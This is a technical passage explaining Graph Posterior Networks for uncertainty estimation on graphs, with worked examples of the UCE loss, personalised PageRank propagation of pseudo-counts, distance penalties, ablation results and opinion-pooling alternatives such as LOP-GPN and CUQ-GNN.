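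Take a node with three possible classes, a budget of 100 for each, and densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0 at its latent position. Its pseudo-counts are 8, 1 and 0, so $\alpha=(9,2,1)$ and $\alpha_0=12$. For whole numbers, a difference of digamma values is a sum of fractions. If the first class is the true one, the UCE is

$$\psi(12)-\psi(9)=\tfrac19+\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{11}=0.302.$$

The entropy of this distribution is −2.46. With $\lambda=10^{-3}$, GPN's setting for CoraML, the entropy term adds 0.002 and the loss is 0.304. The table compares other counts for the same node.

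| Pseudo-counts | UCE | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.500 | −0.69 | 1.501 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.302 | −2.46 | 0.304 |
| 80, 10, 0 | 0.139 | −5.54 | 0.144 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 2.020 | −2.46 | 2.022 |

More evidence for the right class lowers the loss even when the proportions hardly change, as in the second and third rows. Evidence for the wrong class gives a higher loss than no evidence.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how far this goes. Suppose a node has $n$ pseudo-counts in its true class and none elsewhere. The derivative of its loss with respect to $n$ is

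$$(\lambda n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{C-1}\frac1{(n+k)^2},$$

so the loss is lowest at $n=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the ideal evidence is one count, exactly what the Bayesian update adds for one observed label. With $\lambda=10^{-3}$ it is 1,000 counts, and with the $10^{-5}$ that Charpentier and colleagues used for PostNet it is 100,000. The budget and the shared encoder prevent a network from setting each node's counts separately, so actual counts may be much lower. Still, with such weights the loss no longer corresponds to counting labels, even before one asks what it implies for infinite data.

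Training adjusts the encoder and the flows together, but GPN first fits only the flows to the latent positions for five passes through the data, because a flow whose mass lies far from every node gives almost no evidence to learn from. PostNet rescales the encoder's output for the same reason. When Charpentier and colleagues fitted the flows to an already trained encoder, accuracy on Segment was 18.9% without this rescaling and 93.9% with it.

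### What happens far from the data

Stadler and colleagues prove that evidence disappears for extreme features, using a theorem from *Natural Posterior Network*. A ReLU encoder divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts in each as a linear map plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. The theorem requires that the rows of $V$ be linearly independent in every region and that the class densities have bounded derivatives. Then, for almost every $x$ and every class,

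$$P\big(f(\delta x)\mid c\big)\to 0\quad\text{as }\delta\to\infty .$$

As $\delta$ grows, $\delta x$ moves along a straight line and eventually stays in one region, where the latent position is $\delta Vx+a$. This position goes to infinity unless $Vx=0$, a negligible exception when the rows of $V$ are independent. A density that integrates to one and cannot change abruptly must approach zero at infinity. For a node without neighbours, all pseudo-counts therefore approach zero and the prediction returns to the prior, as the first axiom of Stadler and colleagues requires.

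Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, show that the condition on $V$ cannot hold everywhere in a ReLU network of this kind. Their simplest example is the encoder $z=\max(0,x)$, which maps both −1 and −1,000,000 to the latent position 0. If a class has a standard normal density centred there and a budget of 100, both inputs receive 40 pseudo-counts, the maximum for any input. In higher dimensions the same happens along every direction that switches off all hidden units, and these directions fill a cone of positive volume, so "almost every $x$" is too strong.

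The practical effect depends on the size of the cone. If each of 64 hidden units were on or off at random, a given direction would switch all of them off with probability $2^{-64}$. Trained weights are not random, so this figure is only a rough indication of scale. Charpentier and colleagues argued in the 2021 paper that the condition is realistic for trained networks whose output is not constant. The measurements so far are consistent with this claim. GPN's feature evidence detected normally distributed noise with an AUROC of 100% on Amazon Photos and CoraML, and 95.5% on OGBN Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers.

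A more practical limit is that the guarantee concerns inputs that may never occur. For example, multiplying a CoraML paper's word vector by 1,000 gives a vector that no paper could have. GPN's feature evidence detected the milder coin-flip features less reliably, with an AUROC of 89.5% on CoraML and 75.2% on Amazon Photos. Papers from a new field are even closer to the training data, and the theorem does not establish whether GPN would detect them.

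Some changes to the input may also not affect the latent position. In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network trained to classify shapes, which will probably miss a change of colour because colour does not help with the task. They consider it reasonable to define unfamiliarity relative to the task. However, the feature that the network ignores may be the one that distinguishes a new class from every known class.

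### The loss of distinguishing features

Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a citation network in which papers on support vector machines and papers on neural networks are the known classes, and papers on reinforcement learning are an unknown class. The phrases "actor critic" and "policy network" would identify the reinforcement learning papers, but they do not help separate the two known classes. The loss includes only labelled papers from the known classes, so nothing in training makes the encoder preserve these phrases.

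In the example, let feature $s$ be the number of words typical of support vector machines minus the number typical of neural networks, and let $t$ be the number of reinforcement-learning terms. Known papers have $s=3$ or $s=-3$, and $t$ near 0. A reinforcement-learning paper that uses neural networks might have $s=-3$ and $t=12$. An encoder that keeps both features places this paper far from the known papers, but one that keeps only $s$ places it in the middle of the neural-network class, where it receives full evidence. The second encoder can have the lower loss, because dropping the small variation in $t$ packs the known papers more tightly and raises their density.

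The first theorem of Hart and colleagues generalises this point. If the known classes do not overlap in feature space, a sufficiently flexible encoder and flows can bring the UCE arbitrarily close to zero. The construction maps each class into its own small ball in the latent space and spreads the class density evenly over it. With seven classes, 20 labelled papers in each, two latent dimensions and balls of radius 1, every known paper has about 6.4 pseudo-counts and a UCE of 0.63. Reducing the radius to 0.1 gives about 637 pseudo-counts and a UCE of 0.009. As the radius goes to zero, evidence goes to infinity and the UCE to zero. The construction does not restrict where inputs outside the known classes go, so they can land in the same balls.

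A further theorem assumes that the flow always matches the true density of the latent positions. The encoder that minimises the UCE then maps each class to its own separate points, discarding all variation within the class. Whether the model detects an unknown class depends on which other inputs the encoder maps to those points. If it can map only inputs within some distance $\delta$ of a known class there, everything farther away is detectable. This condition assumes most of what one would want to prove, that the encoder keeps distant inputs apart. For an unknown node closer than $\delta$, Hart and colleagues describe two encoders with zero loss, one of which gives the node infinite evidence and the other none.

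Edges do not necessarily help identify unknown nodes. If the unknown nodes resemble one known class in their features and link only to that class and to one another, they can have arbitrarily high evidence even when the model classifies every known node correctly. This holds whenever each node's aggregated evidence lies between the lowest and highest feature evidence among its neighbours, as it does under averaging. For example, if the model mistakenly assigns evidence of 1,000 to a node and all its neighbours, their average is also 1,000.

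These theorems show what the loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that real classes overlap, that an ordinary encoder is not arbitrarily flexible, and that a large enough entropy weight could invalidate some of the results. The single-node calculation above supports the last point, since with $\lambda=10^{-3}$ the loss is lowest at 1,000 counts rather than at infinite evidence. But the entropy term also covers only labelled nodes, so it does no more than the UCE to make the encoder keep "actor critic". On CoraML, GPN's feature evidence still detected withheld classes far better than guessing, so the features were only partly lost.

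### Two penalties on distance

Hart and colleagues add a penalty that covers every edge, including those between unlabelled nodes. One version applies to latent positions:

$$R_D=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2 .$$

The other version applies to feature evidence. It sums, over the edges, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions between the Dirichlet distributions of the two connected nodes. This divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they differ. This version is useful because nearby latent positions can have very different densities. Hart and colleagues chose the version and the weight for each dataset using the cross-entropy on validation nodes.

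Pulling linked nodes together in latent space can indirectly discourage the encoder from merging distant inputs. This relies on homophily. A penalty that preserved all distances would be more direct, but it would conflict with the UCE, which rewards packing each class tightly. Suppose two linked reinforcement-learning papers have $s=3$ and $s=-3$. An encoder that keeps only $s$ puts them 6 apart and incurs a penalty of 36. If it also uses the reinforcement-learning terms, it can place both papers at one position and avoid the penalty, so those terms become useful in training. If all reinforcement-learning papers have $s=-3$, however, the penalty between them is already zero and the encoder can go on ignoring the terms. Too large a weight on the penalty is also harmful because a constant encoder incurs no penalty, and Hart and colleagues saw the latent positions degenerate at such weights.

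They tested the method on eight datasets with some classes withheld. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) for detecting nodes from those classes by their total evidence.

| Dataset | Aggregated: GPN | Aggregated: with penalty | Features only: GPN | Features only: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 86.3 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 76.1 |
| CiteSeer | 70.7 | 79.0 | 66.7 | 73.2 |
| PubMed | 73.9 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
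| Amazon Computers | 87.6 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Amazon Photos | 92.0 | 92.3 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Coauthor CS | 92.9 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Coauthor Physics | 94.5 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| OGBN Arxiv | 74.8 | 74.5 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

With aggregated evidence, the score rose on five datasets and fell slightly on three. It rose by more than two points only on CiteSeer and PubMed. With feature evidence, which the theorems are mainly about, the score rose on six datasets but fell on CoraML and Amazon Computers.

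The penalty accounts for only part of these gains, because Hart and colleagues also retuned the entropy weight and the encoder's activation function, which is a ReLU in GPN. On CiteSeer, retuning alone raised the aggregated score from 70.7% to 78.0%, and the penalty added 1.0 point. On CoraML, the penalty added 0.2 points, less than the margin of 0.8 that Stadler and colleagues report for GPN in a similar test. The penalty helped most on PubMed, where it added 3.4 of the 7.9 points gained.

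The chosen weights also suggest that the penalty has little effect on some datasets. On CiteSeer the weight was $10^{-9.5}$. An average squared distance of 1, summed over 10,674 edges, would add about 0.000003 to the loss. The penalty could influence training only if typical distances or divergences were very large.

Hart and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty identifies wrong predictions on unmodified graphs. With the largest class probability as the score, their AUROC was lower than GPN's on seven of the eight datasets; on CoraML it was 75.8%, compared with 81.2% for GPN. Yet their reported AUPR was much higher, at 99.1% on Coauthor Physics compared with 41.4% for GPN. When errors are rare, an AUPR of 99.1% for detecting them requires nearly every error to rank above nearly every correct prediction. That would put the AUROC close to 100%, but the reported value is 89.9%. Hart and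 colleagues most likely computed AUPR with correct predictions as the positive class, in which case their values are not comparable with GPN's.

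## Spreading the counts with personalised PageRank

The examples so far took a plain average of a paper's evidence and its neighbours'. GPN averages over the whole graph and gives distant nodes less weight. The weights come from personalised PageRank (PPR), a variant of PageRank, which ranks web pages by how often a random surfer would visit them.

PPR always keeps some weight on the node itself, which prevents the counts from becoming identical as they spread across the graph. Repeating the plain average over a node and its neighbours many times would be a simpler way to reach distant nodes, but on a connected graph all nodes would end up with the same counts. A GCN with many layers has a similar problem.

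### A walk that keeps restarting

Suppose a walker starts at node $v$. At each step the walker jumps back to $v$ with probability $a$, the teleport probability, and otherwise follows a random link from the current node. Let $T=D^{-1}A$ hold the chances of moving from one node to another by a link, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each node's number of links. Each row of $T$ sums to one. Let the row vector $\pi_v$ hold the long-run share of time that the walker spends at each node. The walker arrives at a node either by a link or by a restart, so

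$$\pi_v=(1-a)\,\pi_v T+a\,e_v ,$$

where $e_v$ has a 1 at $v$ and zeros elsewhere. Solving for $\pi_v$ and stacking the results for all starting nodes gives the PPR matrix

$$\Pi=a\,\big(I-(1-a)T\big)^{-1}=a\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-a)^kT^k .$$

The inverse exists because no eigenvalue of $T$ exceeds 1, so every eigenvalue of $I-(1-a)T$ is at least $a$. The sum on the right gives the same weights. The walker has followed $k$ links since its last restart with probability $a(1-a)^k$, and $T^k$ gives its position after those links. The average of $k$ is $(1-a)/a$, so a smaller teleport probability $a$ draws on a wider neighbourhood. The average is 9 links for $a=0.1$ and 4 for $a=0.2$.

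Each row of $\Pi$ also sums to one, because the walker is always at some node. Multiplying the nodes' counts by the weights in row $v$ and adding the products therefore gives a weighted average of those counts.

### Ten steps instead of a matrix inverse

The matrix $\Pi$ has an entry for every pair of nodes. For OGBN Arxiv, with its 169,343 papers, that is 28.7 billion entries, or about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, avoid computing it. (Later papers cite the first author as Gasteiger.) Their method, APPNP, first computes class scores for each node from its own features. It puts these scores in a matrix $H$, with one row per node, and repeats

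$$Z^{(k+1)}=(1-a)\,T Z^{(k)}+a\,H,\qquad Z^{(0)}=H .$$

Each step mixes the neighbours' current values and then adds back a share of the node's original values. A final softmax turns the propagated scores into probabilities. GPN uses the same iteration, but the rows of $H$ contain feature counts instead of class scores.

After $K$ steps the result is

$$Z^{(K)}=\Big((1-a)^K T^K+a\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-a)^kT^k\Big)H .$$

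The sum agrees with the exact series up to walks of $K-1$ links. The other term gives the remaining weight, $(1-a)^K$, to walks of exactly $K$ links, whereas exact PPR spreads it over all walks of $K$ links or more. No weight is lost, so the rows still sum to one. With $a=0.1$ and $K=10$, the remaining weight is 35%. Even so, the approximation had little effect on accuracy. On CoraML, exact PPR classified 85.3% of papers correctly, compared with 85.1% for ten steps and 83.4% for a tuned GCN.

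The iteration converges if no eigenvalue of its matrix exceeds 1 in size, which holds for $T$ and for the symmetric matrix that Klicpera and colleagues use by default. *Predict then Propagate* and *Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network* (2022) both state the condition as a determinant of at most 1, which does not guarantee convergence. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1 has a determinant of 0.3, but with $a=0.1$ each step would multiply the first value by 2.7.

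The computation in one step is proportional to the number of links times the number of classes. Ten steps take about 1.1 million multiplications on CoraML and 926 million on OGBN Arxiv. In the experiments of Klicpera and colleagues, exact PPR ran out of memory on PubMed, which has 19,717 papers and therefore 389 million pairs of papers. APPNP ran on PubMed, and its training epochs took about 25% longer than a GCN's on average over four datasets.

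They also varied the number of steps. Without restarts ($a=0$), accuracy collapsed as the number of steps grew. With $a=0.1$, it rose and then levelled off at around ten steps, which was also the greatest distance from any node to a labelled one. The best teleport probability was between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the dataset. Stadler and colleagues used ten steps for GPN, with a teleport probability of 0.1 on CoraML and 0.2 on OGBN Arxiv.

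### Which matrix to spread with

The counts keep their scale only if each row of weights sums to one. The matrix $T$ ensures this, but Klicpera and colleagues use the symmetric matrix $\hat A$ from the GCN, with entries $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$. Using $\hat A$ multiplies the PPR weight of node $u$ for node $v$ by $\sqrt{d_v/d_u}$, so a well-connected node among poorly connected ones has weights that sum to more than one.

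Suppose one paper is linked to 100 others that have no further links, except that every paper is also linked to itself. If $a=0.1$ and every paper has feature evidence of 100, spreading with $T$ leaves all of them at 100. Spreading with $\hat A$ gives the central paper 478 and each of the others 73, although all the papers' features are equally familiar.

This matters less for class scores, because multiplying all of a node's scores by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest. With counts, the total itself measures epistemic uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues state that GPN's weights sum to one, so their formula requires $T$ or another matrix whose rows sum to one. Anyone rebuilding GPN from standard software needs to check which matrix it uses. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.appnp*, part of a widely used library for graph networks,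 implements APPNP with the symmetric matrix.

In two papers about GPN, one on opinion pooling and the other *CUQ-GNN*, Damke and Hüllermeier give a different formula for the PPR matrix, $(aI+(1-a)\hat A)^L$. This is a lazy walk, in which the walker stays put with probability $a$ at each of $L$ steps but never jumps back to the start. With $a=0.1$, the chance of not having moved after ten steps is one in ten billion, whereas PPR always leaves at least a tenth of the weight on the starting node. As $L$ grows, the lazy walk's distribution on any connected graph stops depending on the starting node, so it does not converge to PPR.

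Both papers also define $\hat A$ as $AD^{-1}$, whose columns sum to one instead of its rows. A hub whose neighbours have no other links would then collect the sum of their counts rather than the average. Damke and Hüllermeier describe GPN in words as a weighted average that favours close neighbours. This fits PPR, so the printed formula is probably a notation error.

### The complete algorithm

For a graph with $C$ classes and a certainty budget $N$, GPN makes its predictions in five steps:

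1. The encoder maps each node's features to a latent position, $z_v=f(x_v)$.
2. The flows, one per class, convert this position into feature counts, $\beta^{\text{ft}}_{v,c}=\frac{N}{C}P(z_v\mid c)$, by density estimation.
3. Ten steps of the iteration spread the counts of each class, which approximates $\beta^{\text{agg}}_{v,c}=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\beta^{\text{ft}}_{u,c}$.
4. A uniform prior adds one count per class, $\alpha_{v,c}=1+\beta^{\text{agg}}_{v,c}$.
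5. The class probabilities are $\alpha_{v,c}/\alpha_{v,0}$, where $\alpha_{v,0}$ is the sum over classes. The aleatoric score is minus the largest of these probabilities, and the epistemic score is $-\alpha_{v,0}$.

The feature counts from step 2 give a second pair of scores that exclude network effects. Because the PageRank weights sum to one, adding the prior before or after spreading gives the same result.

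Training applies the loss only at labelled nodes, but the gradient passes back through the spreading step. A labelled paper therefore also affects how the encoder and flows treat the features of nearby unlabelled papers.

### A corrupted node beside a clean one

Let two nodes, A and B, be linked only to each other, without links to themselves, and let $a=0.2$. The walker alternates between them until a restart. Starting from A, the walker is at A after an even number of links, which has a total weight of

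$$0.2\,(1+0.8^2+0.8^4+\dots)=\frac{0.2}{1-0.64}=0.556 ,$$

and at B with the remaining weight of 0.444. Suppose that A has familiar features and B has corrupted ones, so that B's counts are zero.

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature counts | (40, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Aggregated counts | (22.2, 0) | (17.8, 0) |
| Dirichlet parameters | (23.2, 1) | (18.8, 1) |
| Probability of the first class | 95.9% | 94.9% |
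| Feature evidence | 40 | 0 |
| Aggregated evidence | 22.2 | 17.8 |

Before spreading, B has a probability of 50% for each class. Afterwards, GPN assigns it to the first class with almost the same confidence as A. These results use the exact PPR values. After ten steps, the iteration gives 24.1 counts to A and 15.9 to B, because the values swing back and forth between the two nodes as they converge. If each node also had a link to itself, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the iteration would reach them in one step.

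B stands out only in its feature evidence. Its aggregated evidence of 17.8 is lower than A's, but uncorrupted nodes in the same dataset may have even less. For example, two clean nodes with 15 feature counts each, linked only to each other, still have 15 each after spreading, so GPN ranks both as more uncertain than the corrupted B. In a large graph, the corruption affects B's aggregated evidence even less. When nodes have many links, the random walk rarely returns to its starting node except by restarting, so with $a=0.1$ a node's own features get little more than a tenth of the weight. On CoraML, aggregated evidence separated papers with normally distributed noise from clean ones with an AUROC of only 56.5%.

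Spreading counts also protects the neighbours of a corrupted node. In the example, B's zero counts reduce A's evidence but do not favour any class. Under APPNP, B's strange features could instead produce very uneven class scores, say 0 for the first class and 500 for the second. If A had scores of 40 and 0, spreading would give it 22 and 222, and A's predicted class would change too.

### The second and third axioms

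Summing the aggregated counts over the classes gives

$$\alpha^{\text{agg}}_{v,0}=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\alpha^{\text{ft}}_{u,0},$$

where $\alpha^{\text{ft}}_{u,0}$ and $\alpha^{\text{agg}}_{v,0}$ denote feature and aggregated evidence, without the prior. A linked neighbour always has a positive weight, so more feature evidence at the neighbour means more aggregated evidence at $v$. This is the second theorem of Stadler and colleagues, and it establishes Axiom 2. In the example, ten more counts at A would give B another 4.4.

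The proof covers total evidence but not other measures of epistemic uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues mention differential entropy as an alternative, but it can indicate more uncertainty when total evidence indicates less. If a neighbour's new evidence for the second class changes a node's aggregated counts from (100, 0) to (100, 10), the total rises by ten, but the differential entropy also rises, from −3.63 to −2.18, because the distribution moves away from the corner and widens.

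Their third theorem concerns Axiom 3 and has two parts. It considers the class proportions before the prior enters, and measures aleatoric uncertainty by their entropy. The aggregated proportions are a weighted average of the proportions at all nodes, with weights

$$\Pi'_{vu}=\frac{\Pi_{vu}\,\alpha^{\text{ft}}_{u,0}}{\sum_w\Pi_{vw}\,\alpha^{\text{ft}}_{w,0}} .$$

A node with little evidence therefore has little influence on the proportions, however close it is. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. This proves the first part, that a node's aleatoric uncertainty cannot fall below the weighted average of the uncertainties in its surroundings. Adding the uniform prior can only raise it.

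Despite that lower bound, a node can become less uncertain when a neighbour becomes more ambiguous. The two neighbours in the earlier example, with counts of (90, 10) and (10, 90), have an average of (50, 50), which gives the maximum entropy of 0.693. If the second neighbour's counts change to (50, 50), the average becomes (70, 30) and its entropy falls to 0.611. The entropy falls because the neighbours contradict each other less, which outweighs the second neighbour's greater ambiguity.

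According to the second part of the theorem, the entropy at $v$ increases if any node gives a lower probability to the class that is winning at $v$. The proof in the appendix moves a small amount of probability from the winning class to another class, and shows that the entropy rises as long as the winner stays ahead. The lost probability can also go to several classes, but all of them must gain. The theorem's statement omits this condition, and the claim can fail without it.

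Suppose there are three classes, and a node with counts of (60, 20, 20) and a neighbour with (40, 30, 30) have equal weight. Their average is (50, 25, 25), with an entropy of 1.040. If the neighbour's counts change to (38, 60, 2), the average becomes (49, 40, 11). The first class still wins, although the neighbour's count for it has fallen, and the entropy drops to 0.959 because the third class has lost most of its share. This cannot happen with two classes, because any share the winning class loses goes to the other class.

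### Averaging is not counting

If we replace A in the two-node example with a hundred copies, each with counts of (40, 0) and linked only to B, the walker from B is at one of the copies after every odd number of links. Together the copies therefore have the same weight of 0.444 that A had alone, and B receives the same 17.8 counts from a hundred confident neighbours as it did from one.

Stadler and colleagues describe GPN as performing a Bayesian update for interdependent nodes. Step 4 has that form because it adds a prior to the pseudo-counts, but these pseudo-counts are averages. Real observations would add up, as counts do in NetConf. The density model sets the maximum pseudo-count, and a larger neighbourhood does not raise it. Consistent with this, Meneghini and colleagues found that GPN's epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant as synthetic graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes.

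Adding the counts instead of averaging them, however, would count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose A has 40 counts, B has none, and the two are linked. At every step, each adds the other's current counts to its own. A's 40 counts pass to B, return to A and are counted again. After ten steps, both nodes have 20,480 counts, all from the original 40. Averaging prevents this growth but ignores how many independent sources agree.

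### What each part contributes

Stadler and colleagues tested variants of GPN on CoraML's validation papers. The table gives their results in percent. For coin-flip features, the score is feature evidence, which involves no spreading at prediction time. APPNP's score for these features is instead the confidence of its final prediction. For withheld classes, GPN's score is aggregated evidence.

| Variant | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, coin-flip features | AUROC, withheld classes |
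|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet, no edges | 52.2 | 8.2 | 83.1 | 70.1 |
| PostNet, counts spread after training | 77.1 | 30.4 | 83.1 | 78.5 |
| GPN | 81.6 | 12.8 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| GPN, log-counts spread | 82.9 | 8.8 | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| APPNP, class scores spread | 82.2 | 8.5 | 60.5 | 84.8 |

Most of the gain in accuracy needs no training on the graph. Spreading the counts of an already trained PostNet adds 25 points, and training with the spreading in place adds another 4.5. Klicpera and colleagues found a similar pattern for APPNP. Its accuracy on most datasets fell surprisingly little when they spread the scores only at prediction time. For detecting withheld classes, spreading the counts and training with the spreading in place each add between 8 and 9 points.

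Calibration is worst when the counts are spread only after training, with an ECE of 30.4%. Since accuracy is 77.1%, average confidence can exceed it by at most 22.9 points, so some of this error must be underconfidence. One likely cause is that PostNet learned counts that suit each node separately, and averaging them with the low counts of other nodes moves the predictions closer to the prior.

Spreading the logarithms of the counts gives the best accuracy but loses nearly all the benefit of edges for detecting withheld classes. Converted back to counts, the result is a weighted geometric mean, which a single low value can reduce sharply. If B had 0.01 counts in the two-node example, A's 40 would fall to about 1.0, compared with 22.2 under ordinary averaging. Familiar papers with one odd neighbour may therefore look as uncertain as papers from a new field. The class proportions are less affected,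 because averaging logarithms resembles APPNP's averaging of class scores, and the two have similar accuracy.

On withheld classes, APPNP's AUROC is within 2.6 points of GPN's, even though APPNP has no density model and no pseudo-counts. Much of what GPN detects on this test can therefore also be detected from ordinary class probabilities after spreading. The counts are far more valuable for strange features. With normally distributed noise, all four variants with a density model reached 100%, while APPNP scored 16.3%, so it was usually more confident about the corrupted papers than the uncorrupted ones.

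The teleport probability had little effect on accuracy or on AUROC for withheld classes within the range that Stadler and colleagues tried. Values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave accuracies of 80.4%, 81.6% and 80.0%, and AUROCs between 86.6% and 87.3%. Calibration varied more, with an ECE of 12.8% at 0.1 and 8.3% at 0.2. Each figure is an average over only six training runs.

### Running time

GPN predicts in a single pass, but it must evaluate one flow per class at every node. The table gives prediction times in milliseconds on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, with an ensemble of ten GCNs for comparison.

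| Dataset | Classes | APPNP | GPN | Ensemble of ten GCNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 7 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 23.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 15 | 6.7 | 48.1 | 54.2 |
| Coauthor Physics | 5 | 10.3 | 35.9 | 108.6 |
| OGBN Arxiv | 40 | 49.5 | 275.7 | 548.3 |

GPN's running time depends on the number of classes as well as the size of the graph. Coauthor Physics has nearly twice as many nodes as Coauthor CS, but GPN is faster on it because it needs only a third as many flows. On Coauthor CS, GPN takes seven times as long as APPNP and is not much faster than the ensemble.

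GPN's speed advantage over an ensemble is larger in training, because it trains one model instead of ten. Training on CoraML took 10 seconds for GPN, 473 for the ensemble and 45 for APPNP. GPN also trained faster than APPNP on four other datasets because it usually converged in fewer passes, although each pass took longer. On OGBN Arxiv, GPN was slower, taking 2,393 seconds compared with 426 for APPNP.

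## When neighbours disagree: three ways to pool their evidence

GPN's average works well when a neighbour has no evidence, because zero counts favour no class. Its result is more debatable when two linked nodes both have plenty of evidence, but for different classes. Damke and Hüllermeier argue that GPN produces the wrong kind of uncertainty in that case. In 2024 they proposed two alternatives: LOP-GPN, which uses a mixture of the nodes' separate Dirichlet distributions, and CUQ-GNN, which uses a graph network to learn how to combine the nodes.

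### One conflict, two descriptions

This example reuses the two linked nodes and the teleport probability of 0.2 from the PageRank example, but both nodes now have familiar features. Node A has feature counts of (40, 0) and node B has (0, 40). At A, the PageRank weights are 0.556 for A itself and 0.444 for B.

GPN averages the counts to (22.2, 17.8) and adds the prior, which gives Dir(23.2, 18.8). The mean prediction is 55.3% for the first class, with an entropy of 0.688. The expected entropy of a Dirichlet distribution has the closed form

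$$\mathbb E[H(\theta)]=\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\,\psi(\alpha_c+1),$$

which here is $3.750-0.553\times3.166-0.447\times2.959=0.676$. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric, and the mutual information is only 0.012.

The alternative is to add the prior at each node first, which gives Dir(41, 1) and Dir(1, 41), and then take the weighted average of the two densities, which gives a mixture with two peaks. Its mean is $0.556\times\frac{41}{42}+0.444\times\frac{1}{42}$, again 55.3%, so the total uncertainty is also 0.688. The expected entropy of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' expected entropies. Each component's expected entropy is $3.750-\frac{41}{42}\times3.726-\frac{1}{42}\times0.423=0.102$, so the mixture's is also 0.102. The remaining 0.585 (calculated from unrounded values) is epistemic.

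| At node A | GPN: one Dirichlet | Mixture of two Dirichlets |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Aleatoric (expected entropy) | 0.676 | 0.102 |
| Epistemic (mutual information) | 0.012 | 0.585 |
| Epistemic (differential entropy) | −1.16 | −2.05 |
| Probability of the first class after one observation of it | 56.3% | 95.9% |

The last row illustrates the difference. GPN's distribution resembles that of a coin tossed forty times with mixed results, so one more toss hardly changes it. The mixture describes a node that almost certainly belongs to one class, but it leaves open which one. A label of the first class is 41 times as probable under A's component as under B's, so observing one nearly resolves the conflict: by Bayes' rule, the weight of A's component rises from 0.556 to 0.981.

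The two descriptions rank in the opposite order under differential entropy, because two narrow peaks cover less of the range than one broad hump. A mixture therefore turns conflict between neighbours into epistemic uncertainty only if we measure that uncertainty by mutual information.

### GPN as an opinion pool

Decision analysts have long studied how to combine the probability distributions of several experts, a problem known as opinion pooling. A linear pool averages the densities, as in the mixture above. A log-linear pool multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its weight. In their paper on CUQ-GNN, Damke and Hüllermeier show that GPN is a log-linear pool of the nodes' Dirichlet distributions. If $Q_u$ is the distribution at node $u$ before spreading, then

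$$\prod_u Q_u(\theta)^{\Pi_{vu}}\;\propto\;\prod_c\theta_c^{\sum_u\Pi_{vu}(\alpha_{u,c}-1)} .$$

This is again a Dirichlet density. When the weights sum to one, its parameters are the weighted averages of the nodes' parameters. In the example, $\theta_1^{40}$ and $\theta_2^{40}$ combine to $\theta_1^{22.2}\theta_2^{17.8}$.

A product of densities is large only where no factor is close to zero. A's density is concentrated near 1 and B's near 0, so the product peaks in between, at a probability that is very unlikely under both distributions. At 55.3%, A's density is about two billionths. A linear pool keeps both peaks and puts almost no density between them.

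The usual argument for log-linear pooling is that it is externally Bayesian. As *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) defines this property, updating every expert's distribution on new evidence and then pooling must give the same result as pooling first and updating afterwards. GPN's pooling has this property. Adding ten first-class counts to each node gives (50, 0) and (10, 40), and their weighted average is (32.2, 17.8), which has exactly ten more first-class counts than before. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a converse, that if the pooled density at each point depends only on that point and the experts' densities there, an externally Bayesian pool must be log-linear, with weights that sum to one.

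According to Damke and Hüllermeier, Stadler and colleagues ran their GPN experiments with the symmetric matrix, whose rows need not sum to one. At the hub in the earlier example, the weights sum to 4.78, so ten more counts at every paper would add about 48 counts to the hub instead of ten.

External Bayesianity is also less compelling for a graph than for a committee of experts. The experts have distributions over the same unknown quantity, so a new observation bears on each distribution equally. Two linked papers have separate labels, so a label observed at one is only indirect evidence about the other.

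### Can more data settle the conflict?

GPN's description of the conflict is right if the conflict is irreducible, meaning that more data cannot resolve it. Axiom 3 of Stadler and colleagues relies on this assumption. Damke and Hüllermeier test it by treating the observed graph of $N$ nodes as part of a larger graph with $M$ nodes and considering what happens to one node's neighbourhood as $M$ goes to infinity.

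GPN's answer is reasonable for image lattices and molecules, where the expected number of neighbours stays bounded. In other graphs the neighbourhood grows without limit. In the Barabási–Albert model, for example, new nodes arrive one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. By the time the graph has $M$ nodes, the $N$-th node's expected number of links has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{M/N}$. A paper that enters a citation graph of this kind as number 3,000 with four links therefore has an expected 40 links once the graph has 300,000 papers. Under homophily the new neighbours eventually outweigh a misleading one, so the uncertainty about the original conflict should have been epistemic.

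Suppose there are two classes, and the paper shares its class with two of its first four neighbours and 80% of the 36 later ones. Then about 31 of the 40 neighbours share its class and nine do not. If we know the neighbours' classes and treat them as independent evidence, each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by 4. The surplus of 22 gives odds of more than a trillion to one in favour of the paper's true class, so more data settles the question here.

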